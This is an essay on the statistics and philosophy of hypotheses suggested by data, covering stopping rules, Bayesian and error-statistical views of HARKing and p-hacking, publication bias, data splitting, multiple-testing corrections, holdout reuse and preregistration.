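Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) concluded in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* that, in general, stopping rules are irrelevant to interpreting data. In their view, researchers may keep collecting data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience". The experimenter's stopping rule is irrelevant because the decision to stop depended only on answers that the reader can also see. Given those answers, the experimenter would have stopped at the twelfth cup whether or not the student had any talent, so the stopping rule adds no evidence for either hypothesis.

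The principle is harder to accept when the experimenter stops as soon as the result is significant. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, considers someone who tests after every observation whether an average differs from zero. If the true average is zero, the chance of a significant result at some point is 19% within ten observations, 32% within 50 and 53% within 1,000. An experimenter who never gives up is certain to get one. Edwards and colleagues pointed this out themselves, but still held that the data mean exactly what they would have meant if the experimenter had fixed the number of observations in advance. They blamed the significance test for the problem. The Bayesian I. J. Good joked that users of such tests can cheat by inventing an urgent reason to leave as soon as they have a significant result.

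The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers admits that optional stopping feels like cheating to some people, but says that mathematical analysis contradicts the feeling. Suppose a reader gives "no effect" a probability of 1/2, and spreads the other half over possible effects in a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as a single observation. If the experimenter stops at the tenth observation with a p-value of 0.05, the data favour an effect by about 1.7 to 1. If it takes 169 observations to reach the same p-value, the significant result does not mislead this reader, because the data then favour *no* effect by about 1.9 to 1. An average that close to zero would be surprising if there were an effect of the size the reader had in mind.

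There is also a general limit on the chance of finding strong evidence against a true null hypothesis. Leonard Savage, who co-wrote the 1963 paper, used it in a debate in 1959. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and an experimenter keeps collecting data, hoping for a likelihood ratio of at least 20 in favour of one particular rival. Every set of data that gives such a ratio is at least 20 times as probable under the rival as under the null hypothesis. The probabilities of all these sets under the rival cannot add up to more than 1, so under the null hypothesis they cannot add up to more than 1/20. The experimenter therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding, whatever the stopping rule.

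In the discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against Bayesian methods. If a man deliberately stopped when the data had moved far enough from his hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether this would mislead Bayesians. It can mislead those who use a flat prior, which spreads probability evenly over all possible averages and gives no special weight to zero. Their 95% interval is the same as the conventional one, so an experimenter who keeps collecting data until p = 0.05 can always get them to exclude zero.

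Mayo complains that Savage answered Armitage with a case in which both hypotheses were fixed beforehand. The guarantee weakens as the number of rivals grows. With 20 rivals, the upper limit on the chance that at least one reaches a ratio of 20 is 20 × 1/20 = 1, which guarantees nothing. She also objects that Wagenmakers's analysis assumes a measure of evidence that ignores error probabilities, so the conclusion stays the same while the chance of reaching it by mistake grows. This objection is strong against the flat prior but weaker against a reader who took "no effect" seriously from the start, because the chance of misleading that reader can grow only up to Savage's limit.

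Bayesians have often objected that significance tests depend on the experimenter's psychology. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach wrote that the tests depend on "certain private intentions of the experimenter", which scientists would not normally allow to influence the support for a hypothesis. This sounds like Popper's warning against psychologism. Mayo (2015), in *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"*, replies that experimenters intend every feature of an experiment. An astronomer intends to use a certain telescope, but taking the telescope into account does not mean taking her intentions into account. Mayo is right about this, since an experimenter can publish a stopping rule or leave it to a computer. But Bayesians do not need this objection to ignore the stopping rule, because the rule cancels out of Bayes' theorem even when everybody knows what it was.

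In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published an apparent proof of the likelihood principle from two principles that many non-Bayesians accepted. If valid, the proof would have meant that error statisticians were contradicting themselves. By the end of the decade Birnbaum had rejected the likelihood principle except in the simplest case, with two hypotheses specified in advance, because in other cases it allowed interpretations that would very probably be seriously misleading. Mayo has since argued that the proof contains a logical mistake.

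### Planning a study and interpreting it

Richard Royall, a statistician who measured evidence by likelihood ratios alone, argued that the probability of getting weak or misleading evidence matters when planning a study, for example in deciding how many participants to recruit, but not when interpreting the results. He also separated three questions about an observation: how to interpret it as evidence, what to believe now, and what to do.

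Royall illustrates the difference between evidence and belief with a deck of cards. You shuffle an ordinary-looking deck, turn over the top card and find the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 with a normal deck and 1 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, so the card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. If you had turned over the four of clubs, it would have favoured a deck of 52 fours of clubs by the same factor. Royall accepts that any card you turn over will be strong evidence for some trick deck, but he says you should still not believe in that deck, because its prior probability was so low.

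Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that somebody has given you a deck of 52 identical cards, and you have no idea which card it would be. The prior probability of 52 aces of diamonds is then one in 52 million. If you draw an ace of diamonds, that probability rises by a factor of about 52, to one in a million. The draw tells you which card a trick deck would contain, but leaves the probability that you have a trick deck about the same. When someone uses the data to pick a hypothesis from a long list, a Bayesian's prior already offsets the good fit, because each hypothesis on the list has only a small share of the prior probability.

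Mayo finds this inadequate. A normal deck always fails the test of turning over one card, so she gives the trick deck a severity of zero, whatever anyone believes about it. She adds that explanations people think of after seeing the data are often very convincing, particularly to those who thought of them. The physician Ben Goldacre found that some medical journals defended papers whose authors had switched outcomes after seeing the data, because the editors trusted their own judgement about when switching was acceptable. This is a good reason to distrust priors that people set after looking at the results, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong for someone who set them honestly.

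Mayo also objects that the planner and the searcher tested the same hypothesis, so a difference in prior probability cannot explain why the planner's evidence seems better.

### What the choice says about the prior

A reader may know different things about the same hypothesis depending on how it was chosen. Suppose a skin specialist picked green before seeing any data. Because she knows something about dyes, she was more likely to pick green if it is harmful, so her choice raises the probability that it is. This is compatible with the likelihood principle, because her choice is one more piece of data. The searcher's choice depended entirely on the measurements, so a reader who has all of them learns nothing new from it.

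The philosopher Aydin Mohseni uses this idea to explain when HARKing does harm, in a paper that is also called *HARKing*. His measure of reliability is the false discovery rate, the proportion of reported rejections in which the null hypothesis is true. If π is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, it is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+\text{power}\times\pi}$$

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and each is tested with a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, then on average 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones give significant results. The false discovery rate is 45/125, or 0.36. If 500 are true, the same tests produce 400 true discoveries and 25 false ones, and the rate is only about 0.06.

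Mohseni compares two researchers who draw on the same set of hypotheses. The predictor picks one at random, tests it, and reports it if it is significant. The HARKer tests them all and reports one of the significant ones, chosen at random. Their false discovery rates are the same, because every reported hypothesis comes from the same set and has passed the same test. If the HARKer instead reports the hypothesis with the lowest p-value, the HARKer's rate is lower, since true hypotheses tend to produce lower p-values.

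In practice, researchers don't choose their predictions at random. Mohseni proves that prediction has a lower false discovery rate than HARKing if and only if π_p > π, where π_p is the proportion of true hypotheses among those that researchers choose in advance, and π is the proportion among those that HARKers search through. For example, if half of the hypotheses that specialists choose are true, but only a tenth of all the possible ones are, the false discovery rate is 0.06 for prediction and 0.36 for HARKing. A reader who mistakes a HARKed hypothesis for a specialist's prediction will then trust it too much. But in fields where expert judgement is worse than chance, as Mohseni says it has been in some political punditry, HARKing would produce more reliable findings.

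The planner has the better case only if there was a good reason to choose green, both on this analysis and on Keynes's account of prediction. Mohseni adds that neither error rates nor severity can explain the difference, because HARKing makes both worse even when it doesn't change the proportion of false findings.

However, that proportion does not measure the number of false findings. If a tenth of 20 candidate hypotheses are true on average, the predictor has something to report 12.5% of the time and the HARKer about 93% of the time. Mohseni calls this efficiency, which is fair as long as some of the hypotheses are true. If none are, every finding that either researcher reports is false, and the HARKer reports one about 13 times as often.

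Mohseni also warns against the proposal to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Many researchers may test their favourite hypothesis first and look for another only if it fails. A stricter threshold makes the favourite fail more often, so they more often turn to hypotheses that are less likely to be true. Suppose 90% of favourites and 0.1% of alternatives are true, and the stricter threshold reduces the power from 0.8 to 0.5. With 1,000 alternatives, the false discovery rate rises from about 28% to about 50%. With 19 alternatives, it falls from about 20% to about 10%, because most searches now find no significant result. The warning therefore applies mainly to very large searches.

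### Missing results about the same claim

Where a result came from can also matter to a Bayesian when someone has left evidence out. Suppose two independent studies test the claim that green jelly beans cause acne, each with a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05. A significant result in one study has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16 in favor of the claim. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend judging tests by the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one, which equal this ratio times the prior odds.

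Now suppose a researcher ran both studies and would report a significant one if there was one. A reader who knows this learns only that at least one study was significant. That has a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 if it is false, so the ratio is about 9.8. If the reader then finds out that the other study was not significant, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{2\times 0.05\times 0.95}\approx 3.4$$

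The last column below shows what happens to a claim with a prior probability of 0.1.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| The only study was significant | 16 | 0.64 |
| At least one of two was significant | 9.8 | 0.52 |
| Exactly one of two was significant | 3.4 | 0.27 |

The reader's view depends on how the researcher decided what to report. If the researcher had tossed a coin to choose which of the two studies to report, and its result was significant, the ratio would be 16 again, because the reader would learn nothing about the other study.

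This is consistent with the likelihood principle if we are careful about what the data are. *Murder and (of?) the likelihood principle* points out that testimony that an event occurred does not guarantee that it did. The principle applies to the whole body of evidence leading to a hypothesis, and not necessarily to each item in it. A journal reader has a report of some measurements, and has to ask how probable that *report* is under each hypothesis. The answer depends on what the researcher would have reported if the results had been different. Optional stopping does not raise this problem, because the reader gets everything the experimenter saw, unless experimenters who never reach significance leave their data unpublished.

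### Missing results about other claims

The searcher also left out results, but they were about other colours. If each colour has its own participants, and whether one colour is harmful has no bearing on whether another is, publishing all 20 results would leave both the ratio for green, 16, and Popper's measure of severity unchanged.

The likelihood ratio stays at 16 even if the searcher publishes only one result, chosen at random from the significant colours. The chance that green is picked depends on how many other colours were significant, but that number doesn't depend on whether green causes acne. A report about green is therefore still 16 times as probable if green causes acne as if it doesn't. Picking the colour with the lowest p-value makes no difference either, once the reader knows that p-value.

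So a Bayesian treats hiding a failed study of green very differently from hiding a failed study of purple. The familywise error rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.0975 for two independent tests in both. Distinguishing them is an advantage of the Bayesian approach, but it depends on the hypotheses being unrelated, which is often doubtful. If jelly beans cause acne, the sugar is a more likely cause than the dye, so hiding the results for purple withholds evidence about green. The other colours also matter if all the groups share one control group, because a reader who saw many harmful-looking colours would suspect a problem with the controls.

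### When p-hacking weakens support

In *The Problem of New Evidence*, Hitzig and Stegenga (2020) try to say in general when a Bayesian should object to p-hacking. They imagine a scientist testing a drug against heart attacks. The drug makes no difference among the participants as a whole, or among men, women, the young or the old. She finally notices that young men who took it had fewer heart attacks than young men who took a placebo. Hitzig and Stegenga compare her with a scientist who predicted this benefit, tested only young men, and got the same numbers.

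By Bayes' theorem, evidence supports a hypothesis in proportion to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence, which Hitzig and Stegenga call its expectancy. They argue that p-hacking raises the expectancy because some subgroup is bound to show a benefit if a scientist tries enough of them. Similarly, lightning is very unlikely to strike a particular woman twice, but much more likely to strike somebody twice. But p-hacking can also raise the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, because the scientist chooses a hypothesis that fits the evidence. They conclude that p-hacking weakens support in some cases and strengthens it in others, depending on which probability rises more.

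To get the higher expectancy, they have to describe the evidence as "one of several subgroups showed a benefit", without saying which. They admit that this seems to break the rule that people should use all their evidence, but reply that a description can contain too much detail, such as the colour of a coin-tosser's socks. However, which subgroup benefited is relevant to a hypothesis about young men.

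A Bayesian can explain the harm without discarding anything. Hitzig and Stegenga point out that adding the failed analyses to the description can only lower the expectancy, which they take to be the wrong direction. But adding them also lowers the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and may lower it more. In the example of the two studies, adding the failed study reduced the ratio from 16 to 3.4. The failed analyses in the drug trial are informative too. If men as a whole did equally well on the drug and the placebo, and young men did better on the drug, then older men must have done worse on it, assuming that the drug and placebo groups had similar proportions of young and old. By the same reasoning, so must young women. A drug could help young men and harm both older men and young women, but chance is a more natural explanation.

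Their other example fits the argument about priors. Mary wins a lottery, and Joe then says that somebody rigged it in her favour. Few people would take him seriously, because a lottery rigged for Mary is, like the trick deck, one of very many possibilities, and Joe could have made the same accusation about any winner. They would take him seriously if he had named her before the draw, because he would probably have known something.

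### Readers who know about publication bias

A reader of a journal usually doesn't know how many studies went unpublished. In *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, Heesen and Bright (2025) ask how well a Bayesian can do without knowing this. They begin with a scientist who knows that journals publish a study only if its result is significant. She should use the probability of the result given that it was published, rather than just the probability of the result.

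Suppose a journal reports an effect of 2.5 standard errors. Before reading it, a Bayesian reader thought the effect was probably small, and her beliefs about its size followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error. If she ignores the studies missing from the journal, her new estimate is 1.25 standard errors. If she allows for them, it is about 0.74. If she keeps allowing for them, her estimate approaches the true value as she reads more papers, whereas a reader who keeps ignoring them settles on an estimate too far from zero.

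The informed scientist learns nothing from the mere fact that a published result is significant, since all published results are. She learns only from how far the results exceed the threshold. Similarly, if we add more studies to the two-study example, learning that at least one was significant becomes less informative. The ratio is 9.8 with two studies of the claim, 1.6 with 20, and almost exactly 1 with 100.

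She doesn't even need to know the journals' policy beforehand. If she starts with an open mind about publication bias and p-hacking, she can learn how common they are from the pattern of published effect sizes. Heesen and Bright also prove that she would sometimes prefer biased journals. If she only wants to know whether an effect is positive or negative, and journals publish only very extreme results, one paper may settle the question, and reading others would waste her time. They call this case contrived. When they simulated the more typical problem of estimating an effect's size, publishing everything was usually better under realistic assumptions about how long reading takes.

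Heesen and Bright are less concerned with this scientist than with the journalists, civil servants and consultants they call go-betweens, who pass on scientific results to everyone else and seldom know what journals leave out. They argue that scientists should accept the burden of making unpublished results visible for these readers, even if scientists could manage without those results. Few scientists do the calculation either, so the case for disclosure is probably stronger than Heesen and Bright's model suggests.

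### What motives can tell a Bayesian

A researcher's motives may affect a Bayesian's estimate of what went unreported. Suppose a reader sees one significant study of green jelly beans by someone who owns shares in an acne-cream company. The reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the shareholder ran two studies and would have reported either one if it was significant. The likelihood ratio for the report is then about 10.2. For a researcher with no stake in the result, the reader puts the chance of a second study at 10%, and the ratio is 14.9. If both researchers then disclose all their studies, and each has a second one that was not significant, the shares no longer matter and the ratio is 3.4 for both.

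Motives can affect the prior in the same indirect way. A researcher who chose green because it would make a good headline probably had no special reason to think it harmful, whereas one who wanted to protect patients from a dye may have had such a reason. Once readers know what each researcher knew about the dye, they can ignore the motives when setting the prior. Motives may still be evidence about whether somebody invented the data, which is the one suspicion that complete files don't remove.

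A Bayesian therefore needs to know about a search when it affects the prior or when the report of it leaves out relevant results. Bayesians and error statisticians have similar concerns about omissions, since both ask what the researcher would have reported if the results had been different. They still disagree when all the results are reported. If the searcher publishes the results for all 20 unrelated colours, a Bayesian will count the result for green exactly as if the planner had found it, while Mayo will reduce its severity from 0.991 to about 0.83.

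## How can a test allow for a hypothesis that the data suggested?

Mayo and a Bayesian disagree about how much the results for 19 other colours should count against green, but neither would discount a second experiment because of the search in the first. If the searcher gives green jelly beans to new participants and tests nothing else, the new data can't have suggested the hypothesis. Not everyone can run a second experiment, but statisticians have developed other ways to let data suggest a hypothesis and still test it with a known error rate.

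Double dipping means using the same data to choose a question and then to answer it as if the question had come first. Few of its critics want researchers to stop searching their data for hypotheses. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, quote the statistician John Tukey, who warned in 1969 against concentrating on confirmation alone: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, want psychologists to explore their data openly to find claims likely to pass a severe test (in Mayo's sense) on new data.

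### New data and split data

A researcher can imitate a second experiment by dividing her participants at random before she looks at any results. She explores one part however she likes, chooses a hypothesis, and tests it once on the other part, the holdout. Fithian and colleagues trace the idea back to at least a 1975 paper by David Cox. Geneticists often do something similar, using one group of people to find promising stretches of DNA and a separate group to confirm them.

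Because the two parts are independent, choosing green in one part reveals nothing about how chance will turn out in the other. If green jelly beans are harmless,

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{green was chosen})=P(\text{reject})=0.05$$

The left-hand side is the conditional error rate, and the right-hand side is the rate that Rubin assigns to any single test. Mayo has no reason to dispute the figure either, because different results in the holdout could not have led to a different hypothesis. It makes no difference whether the researcher arrived at the hypothesis about green by running 20 comparisons, by looking at graphs or by having a dream.

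Testing on a holdout reduces power. Suppose one of 20 colours causes acne and the other 19 do nothing, each colour has its own participants, and a single planned test of the right colour would detect the effect 80% of the time. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so for 80% power the true effect must be about 2.80 standard errors. If the holdout contains half the participants, the standard error is √2 times as large. The same effect is then 2.80/√2 = 1.98 standard errors, and the test on the holdout detects it about 51% of the time.

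That figure applies only if the exploratory half led her to the right colour. If she picks the colour with the smallest p-value there, she will be right only about 44% of the time, because one of the 19 harmless colours often has a smaller p-value by luck. Her chance of picking the right colour and then confirming it is about 0.44 × 0.51, or 22%.

A new experiment does much better. If she chooses with all of the original data, she picks the right colour about 72% of the time. If she does, testing a new group as large as the original one for that colour confirms the effect 80% of the time, so she succeeds at both steps about 58% of the time. The original study had 20 such groups, so the new experiment needs only 5% more participants.

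Another weakness of splitting is that the result depends on how the participants happened to be divided. Someone who tries several divisions and reports the best one is searching again. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) analyses procedures that repeat the division many times, or swap the roles of the parts, and use all the results. The outcome then depends less on any one division. But researchers may pick different colours in different divisions, so the combined estimate may not be about green.

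Splitting does not work for some kinds of data. A biologist may measure the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells, use the measurements to sort the cells into two types, and then test which genes differ between the types. To run the test on held-out cells, she must first sort them too, which uses the measurements she meant to save for the test. Neufeld and colleagues say that double dipping is still common in such analyses, and that a tutorial for Seurat, a popular software package, teaches it.

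One alternative, data thinning, divides each measurement instead of the set of cells. The biologist randomly assigns each molecule counted in a cell to one of two piles, then sorts the cells with one pile and tests the genes with the other. The piles are independent only if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. When Neufeld and colleagues tried this on cells that were all supposed to be of one type, the p-values were still too small, though less so than with double dipping.

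### Correcting for every candidate

A researcher who doesn't want to split her data can test every candidate against a threshold strict enough to let her choose among them after seeing the results. With the Bonferroni correction, a colour passes if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. The familywise error rate is then at most 0.05, even if the tests are dependent, and she may write about any colour that passes. An estimate now has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so she detects the real effect about 41% of the time. This is half the power of the planned test, but nearly twice the 22% she gets from splitting. For splitting to do as well, she would have to pick the right colour from the exploratory half about 81% of the time.

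The correction covers only the 20 comparisons on the list. After looking at the results, she may notice that red, orange and yellow jelly beans together seem worse than blue and green ones, a comparison that isn't on the list. The statistician Henry Scheffé found a correction that covers every weighted combination of the 20 effects, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But it requires an estimate at least 5.60 standard errors from zero, and at that threshold she would detect the real effect only about 0.3% of the time.

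Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, offer a middle course for regression, in which researchers estimate the effect of one variable while adjusting for others. Suppose someone tries to explain people's acne by how much they eat of 20 foods. The effect of jelly beans adjusted for chocolate is a different quantity from their effect adjusted for milk. Each food can appear in 2¹⁹ models with different sets of other foods, so there are 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, possible effects. Berk and colleagues calculate how far the most extreme of all these estimates is likely to be from its true value, and widen every confidence interval accordingly. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the chosen model then contain the true values.

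The extra width depends on how closely the foods are related. If people's consumption of one food is unrelated to their consumption of the others, adjusting for the others changes nothing, so there are only 20 effects and the threshold is again about 3.02. If the foods are related, the threshold is higher, but never above Scheffé's 5.60. These figures apply when the researcher knows how much random error there is. The method also requires the errors to follow a bell curve with the same spread for everybody.

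The guarantee holds whether she chose the model with software, from a graph or on a hunch, so she doesn't have to know her own selection rule. Berk and colleagues point out that she can even change her mind. But she must fix the list of foods and permitted models without using the results. If she later adds a twenty-first food because it seems to matter, or switches from counting spots to measuring redness, the correction no longer covers her search.

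Even with a complete list, these corrections keep errors rare only on average over everything the search might pick. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate had an effect of 4 standard errors and the others had none, and calculated Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the winner. The intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate had won. A government that adopts the apparent winner of a trial of several programmes could therefore choose the wrong programme and be overconfident about its effect.

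### Tolerating some false discoveries

Familywise corrections limit the chance of even one false rejection. But a laboratory that screens thousands of genes may accept about five false leads among the 100 it follows up. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. This is the average proportion of rejections that are false, with the proportion counted as zero when there are no rejections.

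For 20 colours and a rate of 0.05, their procedure lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with rising limits. The limit is 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025 for the smallest, 0.005 for the second, 0.0075 for the third, and so on up to 0.05. The researcher finds the last p-value within its limit and rejects its null hypothesis and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. The procedure rejects all four null hypotheses, whereas Bonferroni's would reject only the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

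This leniency doesn't help the searcher. Green's p-value of 0.009 was the smallest of the 20, so its limit is 0.0025, the same as Bonferroni's. If no colour has any effect, every rejection is false, so controlling the false discovery rate is the same as controlling the familywise error rate.

But the searcher could cheat by adding four tests that are certain to succeed, such as whether teenagers have more acne than toddlers. Green would then be fifth in a list of 24, with a limit of 5 × 0.05/24, or about 0.0104, so its p-value of 0.009 would pass. The same additions would lower Bonferroni's limit to 0.0021. The false discovery rate describes a whole list of discoveries, so it offers little protection to someone who picks out one of them, particularly if she picks the most surprising.

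Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure also needs all the p-values at once, so it is hard to use when testing continues indefinitely. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If all the null hypotheses are true, testing each at 0.05 will produce 100 false discoveries on average. An alternative called LORD bases the threshold for each new test on how recently the system made a discovery. The paper provides a computer-checked proof that this controls false discoveries if the software meets four conditions, and warns that a program can violate such assumptions without anyone noticing.

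### Correcting for one particular search

The Bonferroni correction and Berk's method protect against every possible search through a list, including searches that the researcher would never have made. If we know exactly how she searched, we can correct for that search alone. Fithian and colleagues do this by raising the threshold until the conditional error rate is 5%. In their example, scientists test only estimates more than 1 standard error from zero, and raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 lowers the rate from 16% to 5%.

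If research teams at different universities each use the stricter threshold, in the long run they will together reject only 5% of the true null hypotheses they test, even if they don't know about one another. Familywise corrections within each team don't guarantee this, because a team that makes one measurement and tests it only if it looks promising has no other tests to correct for.

For someone who picks the smallest of 20 p-values, the calculation is short. Suppose green is harmless and beat a runner-up whose p-value was p₂. Green's p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and p₂, so the probability of one as small as 0.009 is

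$$\frac{0.009}{p_2}$$

Green's adjusted p-value depends on the runner-up's p-value, because a narrow win is more likely to be luck than a clear one. If purple came second with a p-value of 0.06, green's adjusted p-value is 0.15. If purple's p-value was 0.30, green's adjusted p-value is 0.03, which is significant. When only one of the 20 colours has a real effect, this method picks that colour and detects its effect about 37% of the time.

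After a narrow win, little information is left for the test, because the test can't use the fact that green won. The confidence interval may be very wide, and in some settings its average width is infinite. Fithian and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise called data carving, in which the researcher chooses a hypothesis with part of the data and then tests it with all of the data, correcting for the choice. Data carving is more powerful than splitting, but it requires a special calculation instead of the ordinary test that splitting uses.

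The table compares the methods when one colour in 20 has a real effect.

| Method | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|
| One planned test of the right colour | 80% |
| Choose with all the data, test on a new group | 58% |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 colours | 41% |
| Choose the smallest p-value, correct for the runner-up | 37% |
| Choose with half the data, test on the other half | 22% (51% if the choice was right) |
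| Scheffé's correction | 0.3% |

The ranking changes if the list is longer or the researcher knows more. With a million candidates, a Bonferroni-corrected test would detect the effect about 0.4% of the time. If a chemist's knowledge of dyes led her to the right candidate while she explored half the data, she would still have a 51% chance of confirming it on the other half.

To correct for a particular search, we need to know which other results would also have led the researcher to choose green, so she must have followed a definite rule. The rule can be complicated. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) describes a machine-learning method for cases in which the rule's effect is hard to write as a formula. But the method still assumes a selection procedure, and a researcher who looked at graphs until something struck her may be unable to say what else would have.

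Some people object that it is circular to test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Fithian and colleagues reply that a hypothesis based on an earlier experiment depends just as much on chance, since that experiment could have turned out differently, and nobody thinks this makes the hypothesis untestable.

### Using the same holdout again

People who build prediction programs often check them against one holdout many times, changing the program after each check. This can quickly make a program look better than it is. Suppose half of the 100 people in a holdout have acne, and a researcher has 101 yes-or-no traits that are unrelated to acne and to one another. She checks only whether each trait matches acne in more than half of the holdout, and reverses it if it does not. She then predicts acne by a majority vote of all 101 traits. On average the vote is right for about 79% of the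 people in the holdout, but it is no better than chance for anyone else. Correcting for 101 tests would not help, because the results of her checks could have led to any of 2¹⁰¹ different voting rules.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, solve this by restricting what the researcher can learn from the holdout. She has full access to a separate training set but can't see the holdout. When she wants to check an average, such as how often a prediction is right, their program, Thresholdout, calculates it on both sets. If the two figures are close, she gets only the training figure, which she could have calculated herself. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, she gets the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops answering.

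The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. If no answer depends much on any individual in the holdout, the researcher can't fit her next idea closely to the people who happen to be in it. With high probability, every answer is then close to the true population value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

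The guarantee requires a very large holdout. If a researcher wants 20 answers that are all within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability, and sets a budget of one, the main theorem requires about 1.1 million people. A standard bound for 20 questions fixed in advance requires about 335. Thresholdout may work well with far fewer than a million, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) proposes a rival method that requires a holdout of 4,000, and reports that Thresholdout requires one almost a thousand times as large.

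Better mathematics can close only part of this gap. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a result that accurately answering m questions, each of which may depend on the previous answers, requires a sample that grows at least as fast as √m. A researcher who asks a hundred times as many questions can therefore expect to need at least ten times as many people.

A researcher can also test hypotheses with less information from the holdout. Suppose somebody else keeps the holdout, tells her only whether each hypothesis passed at the 0.0025 level, and stops after the first pass or after 20 tests. She can invent each hypothesis after hearing that the last one failed, and the familywise error rate is still at most 5%. Every answer before the first pass is "failed", so the sequence of hypotheses she would test is in effect fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues generalise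 this in a second method, SparseValidate, by counting the different series of answers that the researcher could have received. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes another way to confirm hypotheses before publication, for a wider class of hypotheses than Thresholdout can handle.

### When nobody knows the selection rule

Rubin complains that often nobody knows what a researcher would have done with different data, and this is a serious problem for corrections. Berk's method needs a list of candidates, and conditioning on the selection needs a selection rule, which a researcher can fix in advance, as in preregistration. An open-ended search has no such list or rule. Splitting the data avoids the problem because a test on the holdout has the same error rate however the researcher searched the other half. A test on untouched data is therefore the kind Popper had in mind, in which the origin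 of a hypothesis is irrelevant.

Economists have begun to apply this standard to hypotheses from AI models, whose selection rules are especially hard to state. Dell and Rambachan (2026) write in their survey of the field, *The Measurement Revolution?*, that if the procedure that generated a hypothesis never touched the held-out data, "it does not matter how the hypothesis was produced". A hypothesis then has to pass the same test whether it came from an expert's intuition or a language model. In one of their examples, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used machine learning to find what in defendants' mug shots predicts whether judges will detain them. The study produced two new hypotheses, that whether a defendant looks well-groomed matters and that whether he looks heavy-faced does too, and both held up on new data.

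*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) describes a procedure for experiments whose results are texts, such as patients' descriptions of how they feel on a drug. The researchers give a language model some of the texts and tell it which patients took the drug, and the model proposes themes that distinguish the two groups. They publicly archive these themes before opening the rest of the data. A human expert then scores the remaining texts for each theme without knowing which group they came from. The test depends only on the archived themes, so nobody has to understand the model or even be able to run it again.

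If a model proposes several hypotheses for the same holdout, the researchers still have to correct for how many it proposes. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated hypotheses, counts a hypothesis as statistically valid only if it is significant on held-out data after a Bonferroni correction. The correction is easy here because the list of hypotheses is short and complete, even if the search that produced it was long and disorderly.

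Even with a holdout, a researcher testing whether looking well-groomed matters still has to decide how to measure grooming. Dell and Rambachan warn that AI has made it easy to produce many plausible measures of the same thing. A researcher who tries ten of them on the held-out photographs and reports the best is again using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Splitting the data also doesn't prevent publication bias, because journals can still choose to print only the holdout tests that came out significant.

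Splitting the data also makes the history of a hypothesis easier to check, because readers no longer need to know how the researcher searched, only that she kept the held-out data out of the search. The paper alone may not show this. She may have glanced at the full results before dividing them, or read an earlier paper based on the same participants. If the held-out texts were already public, a language model may have been trained on them. A dated archive like the one Modarressi and colleagues propose shows that the themes came before the final test, but readers still have to trust that nobody had already opened the held-out data.

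## Does preregistration help, and on whose view?

Preregistration applies the idea of a dated archive to a whole study. It would let readers tell the planner's paper from the searcher's, but it is less obvious why they should want to. Its supporters disagree about what it is for, and Rubin argues that it does not help a follower of Popper judge how severe a test was.

According to Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), the first clinical trial registries, in the 1960s, were meant to help doctors recruit patients. People only later saw them as a way to stop unwelcome results from disappearing. The first psychology journal to publish preregistered experiments was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, whose readers had good reason to doubt the results. In a stricter version of preregistration, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees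 to publish the study before anyone collects the data.

### Telling predictions from afterthoughts

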